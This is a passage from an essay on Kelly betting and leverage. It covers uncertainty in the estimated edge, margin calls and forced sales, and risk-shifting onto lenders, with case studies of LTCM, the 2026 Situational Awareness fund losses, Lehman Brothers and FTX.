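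Downey reports a different case for caution, made by Edward Thorp, the mathematician who brought Kelly's rule to blackjack. By his own account in Thorp (1997), *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, he had made about $80 billion worth of bets over thirty years. His main reason for betting less than Kelly was that people tend to overestimate their chances of winning. By the 2*k* − *k*² formula, a half Kelly trader whose estimate is double the true edge ends up at exactly the best leverage. One whose estimate is triple the true edge still gets 75% of the maximum growth, and growth falls to zero only when the estimate is four times the true edge. If the estimate is right, half Kelly gives up a quarter of the maximum growth. Downey was only weakly convinced that overestimation explains why half Kelly is so popular, and thought that many people can't stand the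 swings.

Some demonstrations of the danger of uncertainty actually show the danger of optimism. In *Underbetting the Market*, Grant and Johnstone (2025) simulated someone who makes 30 even-money bets, believing that each has a 60% chance of winning. Money not staked earns 5% per round. If the belief is correct, a full Kelly bettor has a 2.1% chance of ending with no more than they started with. If the true chance of winning is 52.5%, that risk rises to 11.8%, and full Kelly grows by 3.8% a round, compared with 4.9% for someone staking 30% of Kelly. At 52.5%, the bet returns 5% on average, the same as the idle money, so its true edge is zero, although Grant and Johnstone call the forecast "only slightly wrong". The smaller bettor does better only because they stake less on a bet that isn't worth making, and they would do better still by staking nothing.

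Evidence from real bets is mixed. In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) tested several methods on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse, starting each time with a wealth of 500.

| Method | Average final wealth | Races bet on | Average bet per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 1,038 | 493 | 12.6 |
| Full Kelly, averaging over the uncertainty | 1,044 | 502 | 12.9 |
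| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.4 |
| Most cautious of three "robust" versions | 1,244 | 250 | 21.1 |

Averaging over the uncertainty barely changed the bets, which is consistent with Abram's argument. Half Kelly did worse than full Kelly, perhaps because Metel's estimates already included the betting odds, so halving the stake was a second correction. The robust method, which selects bets that hold up under pessimistic estimates, skipped about half the races and bet more on the rest. This suggests that a bettor can sometimes gain more by dropping doubtful bets than by shrinking all bets equally. The results are averages of only five runs of 1,200 races each, so luck could explain some of the differences.

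### When uncertainty does matter

The argument that only the average matters works for one simple bet at a time. Suppose the gambler bets on five coins at once, and all five have the same unknown chance of heads, either 50% or 70%. The best stake on each coin is 14.9% of their wealth, compared with 16.5% if they knew the chance was 60%. The shared uncertainty makes the bets more likely to lose together. A trading firm has the same problem when it relies on one untested model for its edge in many trades.

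Uncertainty about the edge also matters to traders who are more cautious than those with logarithmic utility and who fix their leverage for a long time. A trader with a utility of −1/*W* who knew that the edge was 3.6% would choose a leverage of 0.45. If the trader is unsure of that figure by 4.5 percentage points and will keep the same leverage for ten years without revising the estimate, they should choose 0.36, because an error in the edge repeats every year while good and bad luck partly cancel out. A trader with logarithmic utility would choose 0.9 in either case.

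The largest effect comes from doubt about how bad a loss could be. Downey considers a $100 stock with a 60% chance of rising to $125 and a 40% chance of falling to $75. The Kelly stake is 80% of the trader's wealth. Adding a 1% chance that the stock becomes worthless cut the stake to 46% in his simulation, though an exact calculation gives about half of the trader's wealth. The average profit falls by about a fifth, from 5% to 4%. The stake falls by more because one very large loss reduces growth far more than several small losses with the same total.

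*Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) argues that the Kelly rule gives too much weight to rare, large losses. In its example, a bet almost always wins the amount staked but very rarely loses 100 times that amount. A Kelly bettor will never stake more than 1% of their wealth on it, however unlikely the loss, because a larger stake could leave them in debt. Hsieh and colleagues consider this far too timid. If the loss happens once in 1,000 bets, someone looking at 50 past results has a 95% chance of seeing only wins. With only wins in the record, Kelly's formula gives a stake of their entire wealth, which the paper describes as closer to common sense.

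This is terrible advice for anyone who has to pay their debts. A bettor who follows it has an even chance of suffering the loss within about 700 bets, and would then owe 99 times what they had. The 1% limit is one of the rule's most useful features for a leveraged trader, but it only works if they include the rare loss in the calculation.

Hsieh and colleagues make a better point about theoretical models. A bell curve allows losses of any size, so Kelly's rule forbids any stake, even on a very good bet, if the trader can't adjust the position during the bet. They contrast this with a stake of 82% of wealth, calculated from less than five hours of Apple share prices in December 2015. That figure is almost meaningless too, because the standard error of the edge over those few hours was about 26 times the edge. The calculated leverage was therefore 0.82, give or take about 21.

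### When an overconfident trader chooses the prior

The trader usually picks the value of *s* in the shrinkage formula. An overconfident trader is likely to think large edges are common, at least among their own ideas, and will choose a large *s*. The table shows how the choice of *s* affects the correction to the measured edge of 18%. The last column gives the average growth from trading this way on many strategies, if the true spread is 5%.

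| Chosen *s* | Corrected edge | Leverage | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9% | 2.25 | −0.8% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 3.6 | −5.0% |
| No correction | 18% | 4.5 | −9.4% |

Growth reaches zero when the trader sets *s* at about 8%. The trader could not tell from the four years of data that 8% was a worse choice than 5%. They have done the correction properly and may feel that the estimate is now cautious, which could make them more willing to borrow.

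Moving the centre of the prior does even more harm. If the trader believes their ideas have an average edge of 10%, with the same spread of 5%, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 10% = 11.6%, and the leverage is 2.9. With so little data, the trader's initial belief gets four fifths of the weight in the estimate.

A trader can also reach a large stake by being open-minded about whether they are exceptional. Suppose they think they are equally likely to be ordinary, with an *s* of 5%, or exceptional, with an *s* of 20%. A measured edge of 18% is more likely for an exceptional trader, so the chance that they are exceptional rises to 57%. Their estimate of the edge is then 9.7% and their leverage is 2.4. If they had started with a 10% chance of being exceptional, their leverage would be about 1.2. A lucky record therefore raises both the measured edge and the share of it that the trader thinks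 is real.

It helps to fix *s* before measuring anything, and to base it on a wider group than the trader's own successes. A firm that has tested many strategies can estimate it from the results. If the measured edges of 100 independent strategies have a standard deviation of 11.2%, and noise alone has a standard deviation of 10%, the true spread is √(11.2² − 10²), or about 5%. The firm has to count every strategy it tested, including the ones it dropped. Even then, *s* could easily be anywhere from 3% to 6.5%. But a true spread of 20% would have produced measured edges about twice as scattered, so the firm can rule out the prior that would justify a leverage of 3.6.

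## Allowing for margin calls and forced sales

Kelly's formula applies to a trader who can choose when to sell and gets the market price. Traders with large loans often can't do either. If the price falls, the lender can make them sell at once, so a trader can be right about where the price will end up and still lose nearly everything before it gets there.

### How a 12% fall becomes an 82% loss

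Take the trader with $100 million of equity, $300 million of debt and $400 million of the asset. Lenders usually require a borrower's equity to stay above some share of the assets. Suppose that share is 15%. The trader starts at 25%, but the debt stays at $300 million as the price falls. They reach the limit when the assets are worth *A*, where

(*A* − $300 million)/*A* = 0.15, so *A* = $300 million/0.85 = $353 million.

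That is a fall of just under 12%. The trader has $53 million of equity left, and the lender makes a margin call. A trader without spare cash has to sell.

Selling at the market price would not reduce the trader's equity further, because every dollar raised would repay a dollar of debt. But anyone who buys $353 million of a single asset overnight will want a discount. At 10% below the market price, the sale raises $318 million. The lender takes $300 million and the trader keeps about $18 million.

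The trader has lost 82% of their money on an asset that fell by 12%. If the price doubles the following month, they gain nothing, because they no longer own the asset. A 15% discount would have left them with nothing.

The table shows how quickly the danger grows with leverage. The last two columns assume that returns follow a bell curve with a volatility of 20% and that the lender checks the price once a day.

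| Leverage | Fall that wipes out the equity | Fall that triggers a margin call | Chance of a call within a year, edge of 8% | Chance of a call within a year, edge of 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% | 16% | 9% |
| 4 | 25% | 12% | 40% | 29% |
| 5 | 20% | 6% | 64% | 53% |

### Being right too late

A trader with a leverage of 4 has about a 5% chance of ruin based on year-end prices alone, but a 40% chance of a margin call at some point in the year. In about one year in eight, the asset falls far enough to trigger the call but still ends the year higher than it started.

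A larger edge gives little protection against margin calls. Over one month, an edge of 8% a year adds about 0.7% to the price, while an ordinary up or down move is almost 6%. Even if the edge really is 16%, the trader has a 29% chance of a margin call within the year.

According to the trading newsletter Moontower, a trader who uses leverage is claiming to be "right on timing AND path" as well as about the asset. Traders can lose control of the timing even without a margin call. A lender can recall an open-term loan at any time, even if the trader's assets haven't fallen in value, as Alameda's lenders did in 2022.

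### Selling into a falling market

The discount can differ from 10%, depending on how much the trader has to sell, who else is selling and who knows about the sale.

Suppose the lender lets the trader sell just enough to get back to the 15% limit. At the limit the trader's leverage is 6.7, so another 1% fall in the price forces them to sell about $20 million. If selling $20 million pushes the price down by half a percent, they must sell roughly another $10 million, then $5 million, and so on, and the price ends up about 2% lower instead of 1%. But if selling $20 million pushes the price down by 1% or more, each round of sales is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until the position is gone.

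A position's size relative to its market therefore matters as well as its leverage. A trader who estimates volatility from a period without forced selling will underestimate how far forced selling can push the price down. Moontower argues that markets are especially thin after a steep rise, because the investors with some idea of what the stock is worth have already sold and much of the trading is between people chasing the trend and dealers who closely watch their own risk.

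Other traders can also profit from a forced sale. Say an asset started at $100 and has fallen to $90. A rival who knows a leveraged trader's debts can work out that the margin call will come at about $88. The rival sells the asset short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. This may push the price down the last 2%. If the forced sale happens at about $79, the rival buys the asset back at that price and makes 12% without needing an opinion about what it is worth. But the rival can lose money if the trader finds cash in time and the price recovers.

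Holding several assets protects a trader less than he might expect if their other owners have also borrowed to buy them. A fund that gets a margin call on one stock may sell another to pay it, so the two can fall together even if the companies have nothing in common. Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, gives the example of South Korea. Margin loans there reached a record 38 trillion won ($26.4 billion) in June 2026 as individuals borrowed to buy Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and other memory-chip stocks. Many of them got margin calls in July, in the same week as an American hedge fund with similar holdings.

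Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), the hedge fund where Haghani was a partner, went through this in 1998. It bet mainly that price gaps between similar securities would narrow, and spread those bets over many markets. It began the year with a little under $5 billion of equity and more than $25 of assets for every $1 of equity, so a 4% fall in the assets would have wiped it out. When Russia defaulted in August, investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded bonds, and the gaps widened in many markets at once. LTCM had lost about 90% of its equity by late September, when fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to avoid a disorderly sale. Many of its positions later recovered enough for the rescuers to sell them off gradually (Varma, 2026, *Trading 000*), but this did not restore the partners' money.

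### Situational Awareness

The American hedge fund in Brown's comparison was Situational Awareness. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher who had never invested professionally. He named the fund after a 165-page essay he had published in June 2024, in which he predicted that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. He also forecast that by the end of the decade companies would be heading towards single computing clusters that cost more than $1 trillion and need over a fifth of American electricity production.

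The fund invested in companies that would supply this expansion. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it also owned shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The fund also held stakes in memory-chip makers and the AI company Anthropic. It shorted software companies whose products Aschenbrenner expected AI to replace, and it borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets. According to Varma, it returned roughly 200% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026.

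In July both sides of the portfolio lost money. The table gives Varma's figures for price changes between 30 June and 29 July. The fund was betting against software companies like the five listed, though it may not have shorted all of them.

| AI suppliers | Change | Software companies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | −55% | Workday | +37% |
| Nebius | −46% | Adobe | +28% |
| Bloom Energy | −46% | Intuit | +28% |
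| CoreWeave | −39% | Salesforce | +20% |
| Micron | −36% | Veeva | +17% |
| IREN | −36% | | |

The S&P 500 fell only 2.3% over the same period. Short positions normally offset some of a fund's losses when the whole market falls. Here they were a second bet on the same idea, so they lost money when investors turned against it. According to Varma, rival firms that looked at the portfolio during the crisis expected modest hedges but found very large bets against companies such as Adobe.

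On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors to report the 439% return and invite them to add money. Within days he was trying to save the fund. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what happened, based largely on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Banks demanded more collateral, he sold stock to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and shorted it, betting that he would have to sell.

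Much of this was easy to work out. American funds of this size have to publish their US-listed holdings every quarter, and Aschenbrenner was famous enough that people copied his trades.

He also negotiated to sell $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake to a group of investors, but 张 reports in *AI股神”致信投资者* that the fund backed out on the morning of Thursday 30 July. Before the market opened that day, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel had agreed to buy most of the public stocks at more than 10% below the market price. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that Citadel took only the stocks financed with borrowed money and that the fund kept the rest.

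Zuckerman and colleagues also reported that shares of companies in the fund's portfolio rose that day after the news came out. This suggests that forced selling, and the expectation of more, had pushed prices below what other investors would pay. Forced selling can't explain the whole fall, though, because semiconductor stocks in general had their worst month since 2002.

Aschenbrenner told investors that night that the fund had lost 67% in July. Sen and Saini (2026) quote his comparison with a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison fits the lenders and rivals, who had reason to act before others did. The fund's own investors could not join the run. According to 张, many of the early ones could not withdraw money before September.

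### How large and how leveraged the fund was

Press reports put the fund's size before the crash at anywhere from $20 billion to $45 billion. The range is probably due partly to confusion between gross assets (everything a fund owns) and net assets (its equity). The US Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Fund Monitor* also distinguishes the two.

| Reported figure | Gross or net |
|---|---|
| $45 billion at the peak | Not stated |
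| More than $20 billion before July | Not stated, probably net |
| $16 billion of stock sold to Citadel | Gross |
| About $10 billion after the sale | Net, and also gross once the fund had repaid its loans |
| $5 billion stake in Anthropic | Gross, and part of the $10 billion |

The 67% loss provides a check on these figures. If $10 billion was left, the fund's equity at the end of June was about $30 billion, ignoring deposits and withdrawals, which is compatible with "more than $20 billion". If the equity had been $45 billion, about $15 billion would have been left. The Free Press writes that the fund lost roughly $35 billion. That looks like $45 billion minus $10 billion, so it may subtract a net figure from a gross one.

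The leverage is uncertain too. Roytburg says the fund was "leveraged three to four times" but also that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would mean a leverage of 4 to 5. Varma adds that the fund sometimes borrowed more and also held options.

But the whole fund can't have had a leverage of 4 in these stocks throughout July, since a 25% fall would have wiped it out and they fell by much more. Someone with $100 million of equity who put $100 million into the six AI suppliers in equal parts, and shorted $100 million of the five software companies, would have lost $43 million on the suppliers and $26 million on the shorts. The total loss would have been 69% of the equity, slightly more than the fund lost, with positions of only twice the equity.

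The sale to Citadel also suggests lower leverage. A fund left with $10 billion after selling $16 billion of stock at a 10% discount had about $26 billion of assets and $11.6 billion of equity just before the sale. Its leverage was therefore roughly 2.2, not counting short positions and options. The higher figures may describe an earlier date, or only the part of the portfolio that banks would lend against.

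### An edge of 40% and a volatility of 50%

Brown argues that the 439% return should have worried investors, because it was too high to come from sensible bets. He supposes that a concentrated portfolio of AI stocks had an edge of 40% a year, which he considers very optimistic, and a volatility of 50%. Kelly's formula then gives a leverage of

0.40/0.50² = 1.6.

The growth rate at that leverage is 1.6 × 0.40 − 1.6² × 0.50²/2 = 0.32 a year, or about 17% in half a year. At a leverage of 4, it is

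4 × 0.40 − 4² × 0.50²/2 = 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 a year.

The median trader would lose a third of their money each year with an edge five times that of the running example. The table shows the result for other levels of leverage and the fall in price that would trigger a margin call if the lender requires 15% equity.

| Leverage | Growth rate per year | Median after one year, from $100m | Fall that triggers a margin call |
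|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | $132m | no loan |
| 1.6 | 32% | $138m | 56% |
| 3 | 7.5% | $108m | 22% |
| 4 | −40% | $67m | 12% |
| 5 | −112.5% | $32m | 6% |

The growth figures ignore margin calls, so the real prospects are worse. With a volatility of 50%, a trader who starts the month at a leverage of 4 has about a 27% chance of a margin call before the month ends.

Brown calculates that a fund betting a sensible 1.6 times its equity would make 439% in half a year less than once in a century. On the same assumptions, a fund betting a reckless 4 times its equity has about a 9% chance of doing so in any half-year, making the return about 26 times more likely. The return therefore gave investors good evidence that the fund was making huge bets, but only weak evidence that it was skilled.

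Brown made up the 40% edge, and a higher edge could justify a leverage of 4. At the same volatility, 4 is the Kelly stake if the edge is 100% a year, and wealth grows as long as the edge is above 50%. An investor who had watched AI stocks soar for two years might have measured an edge of 100%. But at that volatility a two-year measurement has a standard error of 35 points, so 100% is less than two standard errors above 40%. If the true edge were 40%, a trader who acted on the measurement would overestimate the edge by a factor of 2.5 and could not detect the error with a statistical test.

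### A reckless bet or a bad month

The fund's approach can reasonably be defended. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports returns after fees of −65% for the third quarter and +88.5% for the year to September. These figures are consistent, since a gain of 439% followed by a loss of 65% leaves $189 for every $100. An investor who joined at the start of 2025 would have had more than five times their money after 21 months. Few cautious funds do that well in that time, and someone who wants the highest average return might accept an occasional month like July to get it.

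Investors who arrived later did much worse. The fund was up about 270% by the end of May, but $100 invested then was worth about $48 two months later, and $100 invested at the end of June was worth $33 by the same date. Jane Street said the July loss left its stake in the fund flat for the year, though still ahead since it first invested, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*. A fund's published return does not account for how much money was invested when each gain or loss occurred.

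Aschenbrenner wrote in his letter of 30 July that the fund "came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us" and had never intended to be in that position. Varma also quotes him as saying on a 2024 podcast that "not blowing up is task No. 1 and 2". By his own standard, the bets were too large. Before the crash, Barclays had refused to lend to the fund because it was so concentrated in one sector.

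It is harder to judge how close the fund came to ruin. Moontower says that at a leverage of 4, another 25% fall would have left investors with nothing. The sale figures suggest the fund was further from ruin than that. If Citadel had demanded a discount of 25% instead of 10%, the fund would have lost another $2.4 billion and kept between $7 billion and $8 billion. But about half of what remained was the Anthropic stake, which was difficult to sell quickly. Without a buyer for the stocks that night, the fund would have faced another day of falling prices and margin calls.

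Brown says the Anthropic stake survived because banks don't lend against private shares and so had no claim on them. That protection was only partial, because the fund nearly sold most of the stake to pay its debts on other things.

Varma discusses a different objection, that leverage only magnified the loss and the real mistake was the forecast. Investors valued software companies more, and AI suppliers less, than Aschenbrenner had expected. An investor who held the six AI suppliers in equal parts without debt would still have lost 43% in a month, but would have kept the shares and could have waited to see whether the forecast came true. Varma answers that every investor is often wrong, so a fund has to keep its bets to a size it can survive being wrong about.

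The evidence favours the harsher reading. The fund's survival is weak evidence that its bets were a sensible size, and people could see in June that its portfolio was concentrated and carried a great deal of debt. It is less clear that Aschenbrenner overestimated his edge, because a trader with a more modest estimate and a greater taste for risk could have chosen the same positions.

### Borrowing again

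In the July letter, Aschenbrenner promised to stop financing the fund's investments with bank loans, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown*. International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026) reported that by early September the fund was buying call options on AI stocks, including AMD, Bloom Energy and CoreWeave. 金融界's *巨额亏损仅一个月后重新杀回市场 对冲基金Situational Awareness大举买入看涨期权* (2026) put the cost of the options at hundreds of millions of dollars.

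Buying a call option gives a trader leverage without the risk of a margin call. The buyer pays once, at the start, and can't lose more than that. But options expire, so a buyer whose forecast comes true a month late can still lose the full amount.

AI stocks fell sharply again in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists the fund's positions at the end of September, including call options on Nebius and more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian computing company. Nebius fell 35% in October and SharonAI 58%. The filing doesn't show whether the fund sold before the fall. If it kept its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them, roughly 2.5% of its assets, and its Nebius options probably lost most of their value. Either way, a loss of this kind could not have set off another round of margin calls.

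In a letter dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner set out a new rule: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had stopped borrowing and short selling, was hiring a chief risk officer, and might borrow again at lower levels. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* had reported five days earlier that he was already discussing new loans with banks and considering raising more money from investors in 2027, but had not settled either plan.

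How much he could borrow under that rule depends on the worst fall he allows for. Even on Brown's optimistic figures, half Kelly means a leverage of 0.8, which involves no borrowing. At full Kelly, a leverage of 1.6, he would face a margin call after a 56% fall if the lender required 15% equity, or after a 50% fall if a nervous lender raised the requirement to 25%. A fall like Sandisk's 55% in July would trigger a call at the higher requirement and come close to triggering one at the lower.

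## Counting losses that fall on lenders and customers

Lenders make margin calls to get their money back before the trader's equity runs out. If the price falls too fast for that, the lenders bear part of the loss. A trader who counts only their own money may therefore want to make a bet that loses money for the trader and lenders combined.

### How a losing bet can pay the trader

Suppose a trader has $10, borrows $90 without interest, and buys $100 of an asset that is equally likely to gain 12% or lose 20%.

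| | Asset gains 12% | Asset loses 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | +$12 | −$10 | +$1 |
| Lender | $0 | −$10 | −$5 |
| Both together | +$12 | −$20 | −$4 |

In the bad case the assets are worth $80. The lender takes all $80 and is still $10 short. The trader loses only the original $10, because the owners of a company with limited liability don't have to pay its debts themselves. This trader knows the true probabilities and has calculated their own expected value correctly.

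The bet stops being attractive if the trader has to put in more of their own money. With $12 of equity in the $100 position, the trader gains or loses $12 and breaks even on average. Anyone with leverage below about 8.3 would turn it down.

Economists call this risk-shifting, and the standard account is by Jensen and Meckling (1976). They compare it to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, with only a very small stake of your own to lose. In their main example, a company's owner borrows money for a safe project and then switches to a riskier one. The owner's equity works like a call option because the owner can either repay the debt and keep the company or let the lenders have it. Higher volatility makes options more valuable, so the switch makes the owner richer and the lenders poorer.

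The owner can gain from a riskier project even if it is worth less in total, as long as the lenders lose more than the total value falls. In the table, the lender loses $5 and the total value falls by $4, so the trader, who is the owner here, gains $1.

Lenders who expect this will charge for it. To break even on the bet, the lender needs $10 of interest on the $90, or about 11%. The trader then gains $2 or loses $10, an average loss of $4, and would do better not to borrow. But a trader who has already borrowed at that rate has a strong reason to gamble. They have $100 and owe $100, so holding cash would leave them with nothing, while the bet gives them an even chance of ending with $12.

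Lenders can also restrict what a borrower does, for example by limiting dividends and further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling point out that full protection would require rules so detailed that the lenders would almost have to run the company. All of this assumes the lenders know they are lending. Customers who think an exchange is holding their deposits, as FTX's customers did while Alameda was using theirs, charge nothing for the risk and set no conditions.

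Some crypto exchanges cover a bankrupt trader's debts by taking part of the profits of customers who bet the other way, a practice called autodeleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that an exchange earns fees from very risky traders while its solvent customers pay for those traders' largest losses. This gives the exchange some reason to allow more leverage than its customers as a group would want.

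### Telling a fallback from a taste for risk

Limited liability is a fallback, something a person can turn to after a bet goes badly. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, proved that a fallback always makes people act as if they were less risk-averse. Suppose a risk-neutral person can choose between $10 for certain and an even chance of $19 or nothing. They will take the $10, because the gamble is worth only $9.50 on average. If somebody guarantees them at least $5 from the gamble, it is worth $12 on average and they will take it.

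Curello and colleagues also proved the converse, that a fallback could explain any fall in a person's apparent risk aversion. So an enormous bet may come from an overestimated edge, a taste for risk, or a cautious trader's expectation that someone else will pay for the losses.

### Gambling near insolvency

The incentive is strongest for a trader who is already insolvent. Say the trader has $95 of assets and owes $100. If they stop now, the lender gets $95 and the trader gets nothing. They could instead make a bet with an even chance of gaining $15 or losing $30. If they win, they repay the debt and keep $10. If they lose, they still have nothing. The bet is worth $5 to the trader and costs the lender $12.50 on average.

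Doubling the possible loss to $60 would make no difference to the trader, so they have no reason to limit it.

In practice, many firms in this position do the opposite. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, studied American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the worst tenth on two measures, its equity relative to its assets and its estimated distance from default. Over the following year, distressed banks typically became safer by selling assets, cutting dividends and raising new capital. Outside a crisis, their equity rose by about 0.8% of assets. Even the banks that later failed had usually been shrinking, though losses still pushed up their leverage.

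This is good evidence that the incentive does not usually dominate in banks, although Ben-David and colleagues point out that an average can hide individual banks that did gamble. Supervisors, capital rules and the risk of losing a valuable licence also restrain banks. An offshore trading firm with few outside checks has much less to restrain it, so the result offers little reassurance about firms like Alameda.

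### A thousandfold gain from fair bets

Risk-shifting can also produce an impressive winning record. In *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, Kuszmaul (2026) considers a gambler who makes only fair bets, which have an expected profit of zero. Kuszmaul, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the paper as teaching material for a course on randomized algorithms.

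A gambler who has $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching $1,000 through fair bets, because fair bets leave the gambler's average wealth at $1. In general, the chance of multiplying the money by *r* is at most 1/*r*.

With leverage, the gambler can risk up to *L* times what they have, and lenders cover any loss beyond the gambler's own money. If *L* = 10, a gambler with $1 could try to reach $1,000 in a single bet that wins $999 or loses $10. The bet is fair if the chance of winning is 10/1,009, or about 1%.

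Repeated doubling is a much better strategy. A gambler who has $1 can make a bet that wins $1 or loses $10, which is fair if it wins 10 times out of 11. After a win they have $2, and can make the same bet at twice the size. Ten wins in a row would turn the $1 into $1,024, and the chance of that is (10/11)¹⁰, or 39%.

Smaller gains work better still. A gambler who risks ten times their wealth to gain 1% on each fair bet wins 99.9% of the time. They need about 695 wins in a row and have a 50% chance of getting them.

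For a gain of a small fraction ε, the chance of winning a fair bet is *L*/(*L* + ε), or 1/(1 + ε/*L*). The gambler needs about (ln *r*)/ε wins, so the chance of success is about

(1 + ε/*L*)^(−(ln *r*)/ε) ≈ e^(−(ln *r*)/*L*) = *r*^(−1/*L*).

Kuszmaul also proves that no strategy can have a chance of success above *r*^(−1/*L*). He shows that if *W* is the gambler's wealth, counted as zero after bankruptcy, then no bet the gambler can make will raise the average of *W*^(1/*L*). The value of *W*^(1/*L*) starts at 1 and ends at *r*^(1/*L*) if the gambler succeeds and at zero otherwise, so the chance of success times *r*^(1/*L*) can't exceed 1.

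| Leverage | Chance of 10 times the money | Chance of 100 times | Chance of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 89% | 79% | 71% |

At a leverage of 10, the gambler starts with $1 and ends with $501 on average. The bets themselves break even on average, so the gambler's average gain of $500 is the lenders' average loss. The gambler goes broke about half the time, but can lose only the original $1.

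Lehman Brothers increased its equity about eightfold between 1995 and 2008, from $3.4 billion to $26 billion. A gambler making fair bets without leverage would have at most a 1 in 8 chance of doing that. Lehman's leverage was above 20, and the formula gives a 90% chance at a leverage of 20. When Lehman went bankrupt, it was worth roughly minus $150 billion. Kuszmaul does not present this as an account of what Lehman did. Some of the increase came from selling new shares, and money in the S&P 500 would have grown by about 80% over the same period.

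A long winning record is therefore weak evidence of an edge if the trader used a lot of leverage. Suppose an investor thinks that 10% of traders are skilled enough to be certain of multiplying their money by 1,000, and that the rest have no edge. If a trader achieves that gain without borrowing, the investor should be 99% sure that the trader is skilled. If the trader had a leverage of 10 and could have used Kuszmaul's strategy, the investor should be only 18% sure. The investor would also need to know what losses the trader had risked, which the record of gains doesn't show.

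### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that a single loss can wipe out the gambler's equity and all the borrowed money before the lender can act. A trader could try to approximate this by selling insurance against rare disasters, but a lender who makes margin calls would try to stop the loss much earlier. If prices moved smoothly and the lender could always sell in time, the lender would lose nothing and the gambler's chance would again be at most 1/*r*.

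Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, found a similar limit for a trader with logarithmic utility. Their trader must stop if wealth falls to a set threshold, and then receives a fixed payment a little below it. When prices move smoothly, the best leverage is always below Kelly's, because reaching the threshold only leaves the trader worse off. Betting more than Kelly can be better only if a single loss can take wealth past the threshold to less than the payment. In one of their examples, a trader with $105 must stop at $100 and would then receive $90. One bad step would cut the trader's wealth to about $82, so the payment saves them about $8.

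Real markets are somewhere in between. Prices jump overnight, and large forced sales go through at a discount, so lenders do lose money. But few traders can keep finding bets structured like Kuszmaul's. His formula gives a 66% chance of a 439% return at a leverage of 4. Brown's calculation gave a 9% chance of that return for a fund holding AI stocks for half a year, with the same leverage and a generous edge.

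Kuszmaul's gambler also has unlimited time and lenders who keep lending. Kuszmaul shows that moderate interest doesn't change the general conclusion, because the gambler can make fewer and larger bets. But if interest were high enough to cover the lenders' expected losses, the gambler could not profit on average from fair bets, and the chance of success would again be at most 1/*r*. The result depends on lenders who misunderstand the risk or expect somebody else to rescue them.

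### An altruist's calculation

Bankman-Fried argued that he should maximise expected money because he would give it away. But someone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone has to include the lender's losses in the $10 bet. If every dollar counts equally, the bet loses $4 on average, so the altruist should turn it down.

Adding the missing losses to the calculation is not enough to stop a donor who thinks highly of their own charities. If the donor thinks a dollar given to charity does ten times as much good as a dollar in the lender's account, the trader's average gain of $1 counts as $10, the lender's loss of $5 still counts as $5, and the bet looks good again. By the same reasoning, stealing the lender's money and giving it away would be even better.

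A full calculation has to include other losses too. Customers may lose savings they can't replace. People trust honest firms less after a fraud, charities lose grants they had planned around, and a trader in prison can't earn money to donate. Most of these losses occur only if the trader is caught, so the result depends heavily on how likely that is.

Suppose secretly using customers' money would do $100 million of good if nobody found out and $1 billion of harm if somebody did. It is worth doing only if the chance of discovery is below 100/1,100, or about 9%. A trader who puts the chance at 5% calculates an expected benefit of $45 million. If the true chance is 20%, the expected result is a loss of $120 million. If the harm would be $3 billion, the chance of discovery has to be below about 3%.

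The trader has no good way to check the 5% estimate. Undiscovered frauds leave no public record, and the trader can't ask outsiders without giving the secret away. The trader also wants the number to be low. *Managing risks while trying to do good* suggests that sincere altruists have a similar bias, because people get status for trying to do good before all the consequences are known, which gives them a reason to play down the possible harm.

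At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan said Bankman-Fried regretted making "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported Kaplan's view that Bankman-Fried had weighed that risk against the chance of large gains. This view is an inference about Bankman-Fried's thinking, and a fraud can be explained without a written calculation of this kind.

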